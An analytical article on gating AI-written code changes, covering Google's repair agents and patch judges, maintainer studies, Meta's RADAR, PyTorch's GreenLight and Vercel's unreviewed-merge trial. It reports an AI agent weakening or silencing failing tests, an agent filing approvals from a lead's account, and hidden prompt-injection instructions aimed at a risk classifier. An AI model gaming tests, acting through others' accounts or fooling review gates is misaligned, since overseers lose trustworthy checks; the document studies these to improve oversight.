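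FlowAgent also sometimes proposed undoing the developer's own edit, which reliably makes tests pass again. Developers found these suggestions frustrating, and some joked about them on internal forums.

Google could not forbid FlowAgent to edit tests, because a test goes out of date when a developer deliberately changes what the program does. The agent's instructions therefore mention updating expected values as a possible repair. But the test passes whether the agent has legitimately updated it or weakened it. Google was adding a separate step to check that a fix does not remove tests or revert the developer's work. Such a check would stop the "ignore" label, but it might well miss the test that accepts any number above two, because that change removes nothing.

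### What honest tests miss

Even when a repair system leaves the tests unchanged, the tests cover only some of what the code should do. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, collected 488 wrong programs that three mid-sized models had written for short programming tasks. Of these, 212 passed every test that a repair system would normally have and failed only hidden ones. The visible tests therefore caught 57% of the wrong programs.

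Adding up to 80 further tests per task exposed nearly all of the 212. That is encouraging, but the tasks were mostly single functions, for which it is fairly easy to generate more inputs with known answers, and doing this for a payment system is much harder. The 57% may also make the visible tests look more reliable than they are, since a program with errors that the hidden tests missed would have counted as right. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair*, covered 66 repair systems and listed weak test suites among the recurring risks in how researchers evaluate them.

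Tests can also reject good fixes. In a discussion of flawed coding benchmarks, OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a change to check that particular change, so a different solution that works equally well may fail them. For a company deciding what to merge without review, this error is less serious than a weak test letting a bad fix through, because it only means that a person reviews a good fix unnecessarily.

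### Predicting which bugs a machine can fix

If passing the tests is weak evidence, a repair system can gather more before it takes up a developer's time. Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2026) added two filters to Passerine in *Abstain and Validate*. One screens bugs before Passerine attempts a fix, and the other screens the finished fixes.

The filter before the attempt, called bug abstention, uses only the title and description of the bug report. A small language model answers "success" or "failure", and if the probability it assigns to "success" is below 0.5, Passerine does not attempt a fix. The model also receives five guidelines that the researchers drew from 50 other bugs. According to these, a promising report describes the problem clearly, locates it in the code, calls for a small local fix, explains how to reproduce the fault, and contains everything needed to deal with it.

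Cambronero and colleagues tested this on 174 bugs that people at Google had reported. Passerine made 20 attempts at each bug, and an attempt succeeded if it passed a test that came with the real fix and that the agent had never seen. On average, 11% of attempts succeeded. With abstention the figure rose to 21%, but the filter kept only about 17 of the 47 bugs that Passerine had fixed in at least one attempt.

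The filter partly measures how well the report was written. Accepted reports averaged 1,239 characters, compared with 772 for rejected ones, and contained more function and file names. A team that adopted such a filter could presumably raise its coverage by writing better reports.

### Judging the fix against a specification

The second filter, patch validation, first checks that the fix builds, that it passes the tests that directly depend on the edited files, and that the agent's last test run did not fail. If the bug came with a test that reproduces it, the fix must pass that test instead of those that depend on the edited files.

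A language model then writes a specification of what a correct fix should do. It receives the bug report and the original contents of the files the agent edited, but not the agent's fix or the real one. Another call to the model compares the agent's fix with this specification and the test results, and returns a verdict, an explanation and a confidence score. The strictest setting keeps only fixes with scores in roughly the top tenth.

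When the judge model simply read the full record of the agent's work, it accepted 64% of the wrong fixes. Writing a specification first reduced this to 28%, and the strictest setting reduced it to 4%.

The specification can repeat the agent's mistakes, however. One report called for a change to how the program displayed numbers in a particular case, but the agent changed the display in every case. The generated specification identified the right code but omitted the restriction to one case, so the judge approved the fix. In these experiments the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the fix, the specification and the verdict. The specification also drew on the files the agent had edited, so if the agent looked in the wrong place, the judge could too.

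### Three classes of bugs

Cambronero and colleagues applied the judge to two further sets of machine-reported bugs, null-pointer bugs and bugs found by sanitizers. A null-pointer bug is a crash that happens when a program tries to use something that is not there, like the crash on a blank phone number described earlier. The bug report records where the program was when it crashed. Sanitizers are tools that watch a running program for errors such as misuse of memory, and each sanitizer report in the study came with a test that reproduces the error.

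For each set, the success rate is the average over bugs of

c / n

where n is the number of fixes for that bug that the filters allow and c is the number of those that succeed. A bug for which the filters allow no fixes drops out of the average.

| Class | Bugs | What counted as success | Before the filters | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by people | 174 | The fix passed the hidden test | 0.11 | 0.53 |
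| Null pointer | 198 | A code owner or a researcher judged it correct | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Sanitizer | 50 | A researcher judged it equivalent to the real fix | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the classes differ in testing, filtering and the definition of success. For the two machine-reported classes, the figures in the column before the filters already reflect a test run. The strictest filter combines abstention with the judge for bugs that people reported, but uses only the judge for the other classes because the researchers assumed that machine reports were suitable for repair.

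For bugs that people had reported, the table gives a success rate of 0.14 for fixes that passed the existing tests, hardly better than the 0.11 for all fixes. The existing tests had presumably passed while the bug was in the code, so they could show that a fix broke nothing else they covered, but not that it removed the bug. The sanitizer tests were far better evidence because each one failed until the error was gone, but half of the fixes that passed them were unacceptable.

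Cambronero and colleagues suggest a reason for one group, data races, in which two parts of a program use the same data at once and can corrupt it. Adding a lock, which makes one part wait for the other, removes the race and passes the test. But a lock that covers too much code slows the program down, and a Google developer might refuse the fix for that reason.

Adding the judge slightly lowered the success rate for data races compared with using the reproduction test alone. It helped with memory leaks, but the study had only two. "Sanitizer bugs" is therefore probably too broad a change class for a single decision about automation, but the study had too few bugs of each type to support separate decisions.

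### What the filter costs

The strictest filter for bugs that people had reported left 12 of 174 bugs (7%), with a success rate of 53%. If Passerine had shown developers one fix for every bug, about 20 would have succeeded and about 150 would have failed. After filtering, about six succeeded and six failed. Developers would have been spared nearly all the bad fixes, but they would also have missed about two-thirds of the good ones. A less strict setting left 25 bugs, with a success rate of 35%. The 53% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 12 bugs, and the true rate could be anywhere between about 20% and 80%.

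This is a reasonable trade for saving reviewers' time, which was Google's aim, but a poor basis for removing the reviewer. In the live deployment on null-pointer bugs, the system chose one fix per bug and sent it to a code owner, who had to accept it before it entered the shared code. Even at the best rate in the table, 0.62, more than a third of the fixes were wrong. On the earlier assumptions, merging them without review would save money only if a wrong fix cost less than about $130.

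The filter's relative cutoff is another obstacle to approving fixes without a person. The filter keeps a fixed share of fixes, so if a new version of the agent produced much worse ones, the best-scoring tenth would still reach the developer. Cambronero and colleagues chose a relative cutoff partly because the model's scores may drift over time, and it suits a team that can review only a certain number of fixes. For approval without a person, the cutoff would have to correspond to a known failure rate, and the team would have to keep checking that it still did.

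### Would the maintainers merge it?

Google's experts and code owners judged fixes inside one company. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, put a similar question to open-source maintainers. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, which counts a fix as correct if it passes a set of tests. Four active maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. METR told them to judge the changes as they would any other proposed change, but to ignore missing tests.

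About half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests would not have been merged. The objections ranged from poor style to breaking other code or failing to solve the problem.

That estimate already allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. It then divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the models' test pass rate.

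Changes that failed the tests were rarely valid fixes. The maintainers reviewed a small set of them, covering 27 problems, and found a valid fix for only one problem.

The maintainers' refusals can't be read directly as a failure rate for automation. Maintainers may send back a change that works but is clumsy, yet such a change would not be an escaped failure, because it would not harm users. The agents also had only one try, while a human contributor can respond to comments, and the newest model in the study dated from the autumn of 2025. METR says that better instructions or feedback could probably remove many of the objections.

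METR had studied the question once before, when its own staff reviewed one model's changes on 18 much larger tasks. In a separate study in early 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the benchmark's problems on their own. METR thinks the gap between passing tests and satisfying a maintainer makes that slowdown slightly less surprising.

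### A benchmark built on maintainers' standards

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, tried to turn the maintainers' judgement into criteria a computer can apply. They work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, and listed what they would require before merging a solution. A solution must meet some of these requirements, called blockers, while the others only add to its score.

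Several of the checks address the weaknesses in FlowAgent's fixes. One runs the agent's new tests on the original code, where they must fail. A disabled test cannot fail, so this check would reject it. Another limits which files the agent may change and by how much. Each task's author also looked for gaps in the requirements by acting as a lazy or dishonest programmer and trying to get a wrong solution accepted. This is much like planting faults to measure what share of them a gate catches.

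Some blockers concern design rather than behaviour. In one task, the agent had to send every warning through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, so a test of current behaviour could not have revealed the problem. The maintainer's requirements ruled this approach out because a later change to the function would have affected only part of the warning.

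Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and more unstated requirements. For example, if the same bug occurs in two places and the report mentions only one, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%.

The share of solutions that a maintainer would merge, meaning those that meet every blocker, is at least as high as these scores. A solution that misses a blocker gets zero, and one that meets them all gets between zero and full marks depending on the other requirements. If the solutions that meet every blocker earned 90% of the marks on average, a score of 45.5% would mean that about 51% of solutions were good enough to merge.

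The human fixes were also an imperfect standard. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project had merged, and a check of one merged change uncovered a security hole. An organisation that compares an agent with its reviewers should expect to find faults that the reviewers missed.

Scores on the two versions of FrontierCode also show that a model's results on one kind of task may be a poor guide to its results on another. On version 1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 44.2%. On version 2.0, which has larger and less fully specified tasks, Opus 5.5 scored nine points lower, while Kimi K3 fell by more than 26 points to 17.7%. A team that had approved both models based on the older tasks would have had little warning that Kimi K3 would do so much worse on the newer ones.

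## Meta's RADAR: thresholds set by source and track record

Meta keeps a separate track record for some of the automated sources that write its code. Its RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) system lets a source with a good record merge more changes without human review. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR has reviewed up to 25,000 changes in a day.

Some of these changes come from RACER, an AI agent for maintenance work such as deleting unused code, simplifying tangled functions and moving programs to a new framework. RACER follows *runbooks*, which are prepared prompts for one kind of job each. It edits the code in an isolated environment, runs checks, tries again if something fails, and proposes the result as a change. At the time of the study, about 3,000 RACER changes merged each week. People had to revise 41% of them before they merged, so Meta could hardly have approved everything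 the agent produced.

### One change through every gate

Suppose a runbook tells RACER to delete unused functions, and RACER proposes deleting one that drew an old settings menu. If the change fails any of the gates below, it goes to a human reviewer.

1. RADAR checks the source. Meta must have admitted the runbook to the system, and the runbook's recent record must be good enough.
2. RADAR checks for exclusions. The change must not touch open-source code, code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, or code for which Meta requires additional reviews.
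3. A model called Diff Risk Score estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, which is a recorded failure in the running product. The change must rank among the safest 20% or 50% of changes, depending on the runbook.
4. A language model reads the edit and sorts each part of it into known safe and risky kinds. Its confidence must be at least 8 out of 10, and a single sign of risk disqualifies the change.
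5. The approved change waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it. It then merges, provided the runbook has not reached its daily limit.

The safe kinds of change in step 4 include formatting, documentation, extra logging, new tests, tidying that doesn't change behaviour, and removing unused code. Signs of risk include logic errors, large structural changes, slower performance, security holes, and high estimated review effort.

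Deleting the menu function fits the safe list, but the deletion is safe only if nothing uses the function. If another program calls the function by a name stored in a settings file, a search of the code may find no callers, and the language model could be confident and wrong. Adams and colleagues do not report how often changes approved with a confidence of 8 are bad, so a score of 8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance that a change is safe.

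It is also unclear which changes step 4 allows. In one description, every part of a change must belong to a safe kind. In another, the language model may also pass a functional change, one that alters what the program does, if it rates the change correct and low-risk. The second rule would allow a much wider range of changes, and a list of harmless edits gives little reassurance about functional ones.

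Either rule requires a positive reason for the language model to approve a change, whereas Vercel's classifier defaults to low risk when it finds no evidence of risk. An unfamiliar change is therefore more likely to reach a person at Meta than at Vercel. The delay in step 5 gives people another chance to stop a change, but only if someone reviews it during that time. Meta has not published the length of the delay or how often anyone rejects a change during it.

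### Four routes to approval

Besides changes from runbooks, RADAR handles changes from two kinds of automated code transformation, which Meta calls codemods, and changes that people write. The table gives the usual rules for each source.

| Source | What Meta vets beforehand | Risk score | Language-model review | 60-day record | Daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transformation | The transformation itself | Not used | No | No | No |
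| AI-generated transformation | Its configuration | P20 | Yes | No | No |
| Runbook | The runbook | P20, or P50 with a strong record | Yes | Yes | 10 to 2,000 changes |
| Human author | Role, experience and on-call duty | P5 | Yes | No | No |

A fixed transformation is a script that makes the same kind of edit wherever it applies, such as replacing an old function with a new one. Meta approves the script once, and its changes then skip both the risk score and the language-model review. This makes sense because the script contains no language model whose output might vary, so examining it gives evidence about all its changes. But the code it edits does vary, and if the people vetting the script miss a mistake, it may appear in thousands of files.

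An AI-generated transformation can produce different edits in different places from the same instructions, so each change has to pass the risk score and the language-model review. Meta's summary of the rules does not require a risk history for this route, but Adams and colleagues write elsewhere that only sources with an established record of safe merges can join. Perhaps Meta checks an AI-generated transformation's record only when admitting it, but keeps checking the records of runbooks.

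People's changes go through two steps. In the first, verification, RADAR checks that the author belongs to a team with an on-call rotation, so that somebody is responsible if the change fails. The author must also have a suitable role or have made more than ten changes in the past year. Software engineering interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. If the change also passes the risk score and the language-model review, the author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. In the second step, RADAR applies stricter criteria, which Meta has not published, and can waive the later review. Authors can always choose to wait for a human review before merging.

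Meta requires a lower risk score for changes made by people than for those made by an AI agent. Adams and colleagues give no reason, but a plausible one is that a runbook does the same job repeatedly, so its past changes are a fair guide to the next one. An engineer may correct a spelling mistake in the morning and rewrite the login page in the afternoon, and a good record on spelling fixes would be weak evidence about the login page.

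Organisations within Meta can also change these defaults. One, called OrgA in the paper, loosened the risk-score limit for automated sources so far that it effectively stopped blocking changes, leaving the decision to the language-model review. A change that would go to a person in one part of Meta may therefore merge automatically in another, and the company-wide results combine organisations with different settings.

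### What a percentile threshold admits

P5 admits the 5% of changes with the lowest risk scores, P20 the lowest 20%, and P50 the lowest 50%. These thresholds rank changes against each other and don't measure how often changes fail. If Meta calculates them from recent changes, they have the same weakness as Google's relative cutoff for repair agents, because P50 would admit half of all changes no matter how risky changes became overall.

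Meta originally built the score to let low-risk changes through during code freezes, periods when a company stops merging changes to avoid outages. According to Meta's *The state of the research* (2025), the score now runs on a version of the company's Llama language model that reads the code and information about the change, and it has helped Meta end major freezes. About 20 features at Meta use the score, including one that recommends reviewers for risky changes.

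*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk Using LLMs in Release Deployment* (2025) gives a baseline for judging such a score, which is that holding back a random 10% of Meta's changes would catch 10% of the incidents on average. In slides for an earlier talk with the same title, Abrei (2024) explains that because incidents are so rare, the team tuned the score to find as many of their causes as possible, even though this meant more false alarms.

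Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. That is six times better than chance, but the score still misses 40% of the changes that cause incidents. If Meta has 100,000 changes and 200 of them would cause an incident, in line with the earlier estimate of about two in a thousand, the result is as follows:

| | Changes | Would cause an incident | Rate |
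|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 120 | 1.2% |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 80 | 0.089% |
| All | 100,000 | 200 | 0.2% |

Nearly 99% of the flagged changes are harmless, which is acceptable if flagging only leads to an extra review. The unflagged changes are less than half as risky as the average change, but one in 1,125 would still cause an incident. If a review costs $50 and would have stopped every one of those incidents, skipping it saves money only if the average incident costs less than about $56,000. A serious outage at a company of Meta's size could cost far more.

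RADAR's thresholds lie within this unflagged 90%, and the example doesn't show how well the score ranks changes there. If it ranked them no better than chance, the safest half would contain about 44 of the 80 remaining causes and the safest 5% about four, an incident rate of 0.089% in both groups. Moving from P50 to P5 would then reduce the number of automatic merges without making each one any safer. The score probably does better than that, but to choose between P5, P20 and P50 an organisation needs the incident rate in each band, not just the share of causes caught in the riskiest tenth.

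### The record a runbook needs

A runbook qualifies for automatic merging on the basis of its last 60 days. During that time it must have

- no production incidents,
- a low rate of reverts,
- a low rate of rejections by people, and
- at least a minimum number of merged changes.

Meta has not published the limits for reverts and rejections or the minimum number of changes. The minimum matters most, because a rule of no incidents can be very lenient or very strict depending on how many changes a runbook makes.

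A runbook that merges ten changes a day, the lowest cap, makes 600 changes in 60 days. If it caused incidents at Meta's average rate of two per thousand changes, it would have a 30% chance of finishing the period without one. By the zero-failure arithmetic used earlier, it would need 1,497 changes without an incident, or 25 a day for 60 days, to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below that average.

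A runbook at the highest cap has the opposite problem, because it makes 2,000 changes a day, or 120,000 in 60 days. RADAR's changes as a whole cause incidents at about a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, which would be roughly four in 100,000. At that rate, the runbook would cause about five incidents on average over the 60 days, and the chance of it causing none would be less than 1%. Applied literally, the rule would remove a source that is much safer than average just because it makes so many changes. A limit on the rate of incidents, with an allowance for small samples, would treat the two runbooks more evenly.

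Runbooks may never have come close to 120,000 changes, since all of RACER's runbooks together were merging about 3,000 a week at the time of the study. But a source merging 2,000 changes a day, as the cap allows, would pass 1,497 in less than a day, when only crashes and other immediate faults would have had time to appear. If a fault takes two weeks to surface, the source could merge 28,000 changes in the meantime, compared with 140 under a cap of ten. Setting a minimum age for the counted changes would help, as would requiring the record to cover the full 60 days, but Adams and colleagues mention neither.

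The changes also come from one prompt and often one model, so they are unlikely to be independent, and the count overstates the evidence. Meta may edit the prompt or replace the model during the 60 days, and the published rules do not specify whether the runbook's record then restarts.

The rejection rate is useful while people still review the runbook's changes. Once Meta automates the runbook, a change can be rejected only if it fails a gate or someone notices it during the delay, so a low rejection rate is easy to achieve. The rate would remain informative if people kept reviewing a random sample of the changes that RADAR approves.

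Meta can also loosen two controls at once for a runbook with a strong record. Moving it from P20 to P50 admits changes with higher risk scores, and raising its daily cap lets more of them through before anyone notices a problem. If Meta raised the cap only after a period at P50, it could see how the riskier changes turned out while there were still few of them.

An incident breaks the 60-day rule, so the runbook that caused it should lose its permission, even if another runbook that makes identical edits keeps its own. Meta can also pause automation for a particular use. The most severe measure is a denylist, which permanently blocks certain runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive code. The paper does not explain which incidents lead to a permanent block and which allow a runbook to qualify again after 60 days.

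The denylist also excludes runbooks whose names contain certain words, such as "test", because Meta does not want software changing its tests without human oversight. FlowAgent's attempts to silence failing tests show why this is sensible. But a rule about names is easy to get around by accident, since a runbook called "repair failing checks" might edit tests without matching it.

### Half a million changes

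RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes by the time of the study and merged 331,720 of them. Engineers reverted the reviewed changes at one third the rate of other changes, and the reviewed changes caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

They are also what one would expect if RADAR had no effect on safety, because its gates select changes that are unlikely to cause trouble. Suppose half of Meta's changes are simple and half are complicated, and engineers revert 1% of the simple ones and 3% of the complicated ones no matter who reviews them. If RADAR takes all the simple changes, its revert rate will be one third of the rate for the rest, just as it would be for those same changes if people had reviewed everything.

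The comparison also shifts as RADAR takes on more of the simple changes. If it took only a fifth of them in this example, the rest would keep the human-reviewed group's revert rate down to 2.1%, and RADAR's rate would be a little under half of that. As RADAR took over more of them, the ratio would fall to one third, although no change had become safer. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random and that the result is not a causal estimate.

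Meta could measure the effect of removing human review by sending reviewers a random tenth of the changes that passed every gate. The difference in later reverts and incidents between the two groups would be due to the review. The reviewers' objections would also give a direct count of the faults that RADAR missed.

Another finding supports RADAR better than either ratio. Experts examined all of the incidents by hand and found none that a human reviewer would have detected. If they were right, skipping human review added no incidents. Meta does not report how many incidents there were, but the rates assumed above imply about 21. Finding none in 21 is still consistent with reviewers detecting as many as 13% of such incidents in the long run. The experts also did not examine smaller faults that engineers revert or quietly fix.

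Engineers revert RADAR's changes a third as often as other changes, but RADAR's changes cause incidents only a fiftieth as often. Some reverts are precautionary, and some may remove edits that are unwanted but harmless. RADAR is probably better at selecting changes that do little damage when they fail than at selecting changes that are always right. That is useful for automation, because expected damage depends on both how often changes fail and how much damage each failure does.

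The incident ratio also seems too low for the risk score alone to explain. In the example where flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of incidents, the safest half of changes could have up to 44% of the average incident rate, whereas RADAR's changes had about 2% of the rate for other changes. Either the score ranks the safest changes much better than that example requires, or the exclusions, source vetting and language-model review account for much of the difference. Meta has not published results with one gate removed, so another company cannot tell which gates it could omit.

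Both ratios cover all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not merge. People may have reviewed and merged some of those, and authors may have abandoned others. An abandoned change cannot cause an incident, so counting it lowers the rate. In the worst case, every revert and incident came from the 331,720 changes that RADAR merged. Their revert rate would then be 54% of the rate for other changes instead of 33%, and their incident rate would be about 1/31 of the rate for other changes instead of 1/50. These would still be good results, but the revert figure would be considerably less impressive than the published one.

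The current version of the paper gives the revert ratio as one third in its abstract, results and conclusion. An online explainer of the paper, *RADAR* (2026), puts it at one thirteenth, which would make the result look more than four times as good. The explainer's figure may come from an earlier version or be a mistake.

The benefits are large but hard to state exactly. Adams and colleagues report that the median time from proposing a change to closing it was "over 330%" lower under RADAR than under human review. No time can fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long. The median time spent awaiting and undergoing review was 35% lower. Selection also affects these figures, because people would probably have reviewed the simple changes RADAR handles faster than the rest.

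### From P25 to P50

Meta relaxed a risk-score threshold from P25 to P50 during RADAR's rollout. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR now approves 60.31% of eligible changes, and conclude that relaxing the threshold increased automation without making it less safe. The published numbers do not establish either part of that conclusion.

The paper does not give the approval rate before the move, so the size of the increase is unknown. The explainer describes a rise from 25% to 60.31%, but the 25% seems to be the old threshold, not an approval rate. A threshold of P25 admits a quarter of all changes to the next gate, while the approval rate is the share of eligible changes that pass every gate. A source whose changes are mostly simple could have well over a quarter of them below P25. Meta also changed other rules and admitted new sources during the rollout, which could have raised the approval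 rate.

The evidence on safety is even weaker. The revert and incident ratios reported with the new threshold are the same one third and one fiftieth given earlier, and they cover all 535,290 changes, including those from before the threshold changed. There are no separate ratios for the changes that the old threshold would have stopped.

The newly admitted changes are the ones that matter, and a combined incident rate can easily hide a problem with them. Suppose they made up a tenth of RADAR's changes and caused incidents at five times the rate of the others. The combined rate would be only 40% higher than if they had been as safe as the rest. RADAR's changes would still look far safer than everyone else's, and nobody could tell from the ratio that the new group was riskier.

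Meta could answer the question by reporting the outcomes for changes between P25 and P50 alone. It could also compare changes just above a threshold with those just below it. A change at the 49th percentile should be much like one at the 51st, except that RADAR can approve the first and a person has to review the second. If the two groups have similar rates of reverts and incidents, human review adds little at that level of risk, and Meta has grounds to raise the threshold slightly. This comparison would be much better evidence than the one with all other changes, and would require no experiment.

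Starting with a strict threshold and relaxing it in steps is still sound. It limits the damage if the risk score is poor, and each step produces a record of slightly riskier changes. But the organisation has to judge each step only by the changes it added, because a long, safe record from earlier steps can make almost any new step look safe when all changes so far are counted together.

### GreenLight and the trusted author

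RADAR does not approve changes to open-source code, so PyTorch's maintainers needed their own version. PyTorch (2026) announced in its May playbook for AI coding that it would build one. InfoQ reported in November that the result, GreenLight, was approving changes from the project's maintainers.

The plan limits automatic approval to changes written by maintainers who already have the right to approve changes to the files in question. If an outsider proposes the same edit, a person has to review it. PyTorch explains that RADAR depends on trust in the author, and says the aim is to remove friction for changes that are already easy to review, without lowering the standard for merging.

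This is a different kind of evidence from a runbook's 60-day record. Maintainers earned approval rights through earlier work on the project, and PyTorch relies on the decision to grant those rights instead of counting clean changes. This adds fairly little risk, because maintainers could already approve other contributors' changes to the same files. They can now also merge their own easy changes without a colleague's approval.

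The limit is particularly useful in an open-source project, where anyone could submit many versions of a harmful edit until one got past the language model. This is less of a concern at Meta, where only employees and vetted automated sources can propose changes to most of the code.

Trust in the author is weaker evidence when an AI agent has written the code. PyTorch's playbook tries to address this by making people responsible for every line they submit and expecting them to read it all. In May the project accepted unreviewed AI-generated code only in experimental repositories separate from its main one, where mistakes would matter less. If maintainers follow these rules, at least one person has read each change before GreenLight approves it.

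GreenLight can check whose account proposed a change, but that doesn't prove the account's owner read the code. At Bashi AI, an agent filed approvals from the technical lead's own account. An agent with access to a PyTorch maintainer's account could likewise propose changes that qualify for automatic approval and that nobody might have read.

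## Vercel's trial of merging low-risk changes without review

Unlike Meta, Vercel has published its limit on reverts, the number of changes that skipped review in its trial, and the number of those that its engineers later reverted. Outsiders can therefore check Phamous and colleagues' conclusions.

Vercel ran the trial in a repository that holds its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages, dashboards and internal tools, and receives more than 400 changes a week. Until the trial, a person had to approve every change, and changes took an average of 29 hours to merge after they were ready for review.

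### How the classifier sorts changes

One of Google's Gemini models reads each change's title, description and code edits, and labels it high or low risk. High risk covers authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure. Low risk covers visual changes, tests, documentation, code cleanup, and new features that are still switched off. The model must quote lines from the edits, then give its reasons, then choose a label. Vercel chose this order so that the label would depend on the code and not on the author's title.

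Two fixed rules override the model. A change to 100 or more files is always high risk, and a person must review changes to protected paths, the parts of the repository for which Vercel has named required reviewers. First-time contributors never get automatic approval. If the model fails or returns an invalid answer, the change goes to a person.

An author could hide instructions to the model in the text of a change. Vercel strips out invisible characters and runs three simulated attacks of this kind on every deployment. The model can only choose between two labels, so a successful attack would only get that one change approved.

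The classifier labels 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high risk, but only 0.2% of styling changes and 0.4% of documentation changes. It therefore labels 7–8% of changes in the first two groups as low risk. Some of those may be harmless, such as a corrected comment in a login file. For the others, the protected paths are the main remaining safeguard.

### Three phases and three stopping rules

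In the first phase, the classifier labelled every change silently, without affecting approvals. The team compared the labels with its own judgement and spent about three weeks rewriting the model's instructions until the labels were accurate enough. In the second phase, the classifier posted its label and reasons on each change, where engineers could dispute them. In the third, it approved low-risk changes itself, though engineers could ask for a review of their own low-risk changes. High-risk changes got a warning and still needed a person's approval.

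The silent phase took few resources and put no users at risk, but it tested only the labels, not what happens when nobody reviews a change. The accuracy figures may also be too high. If the team kept checking new instructions against the same changes, some of the improvement came from fitting the instructions to those changes. Phamous and colleagues do not mention a separate set of changes for a final test.

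Before the trial, Vercel decided to end it if

- the revert rate rose above 5.1%, three times the usual 1.7%,
- rollbacks, which return the running site to an earlier version, rose above 7.2 a week, three times the usual number, or
- the team's sentiment turned negative.

Setting limits in advance is good practice because a team that is saving hours every day has a reason to explain away a bad week. But these limits were looser than Vercel's safety target, which was a revert rate below 1% for unreviewed changes. Vercel compared the upper bound on the rate with that target. With 671 unreviewed changes, the upper bound would have stayed below 1% only if engineers had reverted at most one of them, while the stopping rule would have allowed the trial to continue with 34 reverts.

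With two to 34 reverts, Vercel would have missed its target without having to stop the trial, and Phamous and colleagues do not explain what it would have done then. Some gap between the target and the stopping point is reasonable, because Vercel would learn very little from a trial that stopped at the first unlucky revert.

The 5.1% limit was loose mainly because the 1.7% baseline appears to cover the whole repository, including risky changes. Engineers reverted 0.39% of the low-risk changes that people reviewed, so the revert rate for low-risk changes could have risen thirteenfold before reaching the limit. Vercel could have measured a baseline for low-risk changes during the silent phase. A limit of three times 0.39% would have ended the trial at the eighth revert instead of the 35th.

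The rollback limit was not very sensitive either. The limit of 7.2 rollbacks a week implies a baseline of 2.4. If the rate had doubled to 4.8, a given week would have had only about an 11% chance of exceeding the limit. Phamous and colleagues elsewhere give the earlier rate as 2.8, without explaining the difference, and say it fell to 1.9 during the trial. They give no measure of team sentiment, the third limit. Engineers may sense trouble that the other two limits miss, but those who enjoy merging quickly may be slow to complain.

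### Zero reverts in 671 changes

Vercel's engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review. Phamous and colleagues give an upper bound of 0.6%, using a method called the Wilson interval. When there are no failures, the bound is

z² / (n + z²) = 3.84 / (671 + 3.84) = 0.57%

where n is the number of changes and z is 1.96, the standard value for 95% confidence. The zero-failure bound used earlier gives 0.45% for the same record. It is lower because it allows a 5% chance of error on one side, while the Wilson interval divides the 5% between two sides.

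If a review costs $50 and would stop every one of these failures, then at a failure rate of 0.6%, skipping it saves money only when the average failure costs less than about $8,300. A wrong colour probably costs less than that, but a mistake made while tidying the sign-up code, a change that can also be labelled low-risk, may cost more.

Engineers reverted two of the 513 low-risk changes that people did review. Phamous and colleagues conclude that skipping review made no measurable difference, which is correct but weak. If review had no effect, the two reverts could have fallen on any of the 1,184 low-risk changes, and the probability that both would fall in the reviewed group by chance is

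(513 / 1,184) × (512 / 1,183) ≈ 0.19

Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small counts, gives about a one-in-five probability that chance alone would produce such a split, so the trial does not show that unreviewed changes were safer. It also does not show that they were equally safe, because the data are consistent with skipping review having lowered the revert rate by 1.4 percentage points or raised it by about 0.25. To reliably detect a doubling of the revert rate from 0.4% to 0.8%, Vercel would have needed about 5,800 changes in each group, which is more than half a year of work in this repository.

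The two groups also differed from the start, because authors chose whether to ask for a review. Some teams review everything out of habit, but an author who is unsure about a change has more reason to ask than one who has corrected a spelling mistake, so the reviewed changes may have been harder.

The headline figure of 58% of changes merging without review presumably describes a period after the trial, or low-risk changes only. In the trial, 57% of low-risk changes skipped review. High-risk changes never do, so the share of all changes that skipped review must have been below 57%.

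### What reverts miss

The revert count misses faults that nobody notices and faults that engineers fix with another change. Two kinds of change on Vercel's low-risk list, code behind a switch that is off and changes to tests, are especially unlikely to cause a revert. The code cannot fail until someone turns the switch on, perhaps months later. A weakened test, like some of FlowAgent's, does no harm until a later fault gets past it.

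The reviewers' objections are better evidence of what Vercel gave up by skipping review. Phamous and colleagues report that reviewers formally requested corrections on 0.9% of low-risk changes. If that is a share of the 513 reviewed changes, reviewers would have requested corrections on about six of the 671 unreviewed ones at the same rate. If it is a share of all 1,184 changes, the rate among reviewed changes was about 2%, and the estimate rises to about 14. Six to 14 is a more useful estimate than zero, although many of these corrections would probably have concerned style or design, and the unreviewed changes may have been easier.

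### How much the old reviews were worth

Phamous and colleagues call mandatory review "theater". Before the trial, people approved 52% of changes without leaving a comment and 18% within five minutes. During the trial, 70% of the voluntary reviews of low-risk changes contained no comments.

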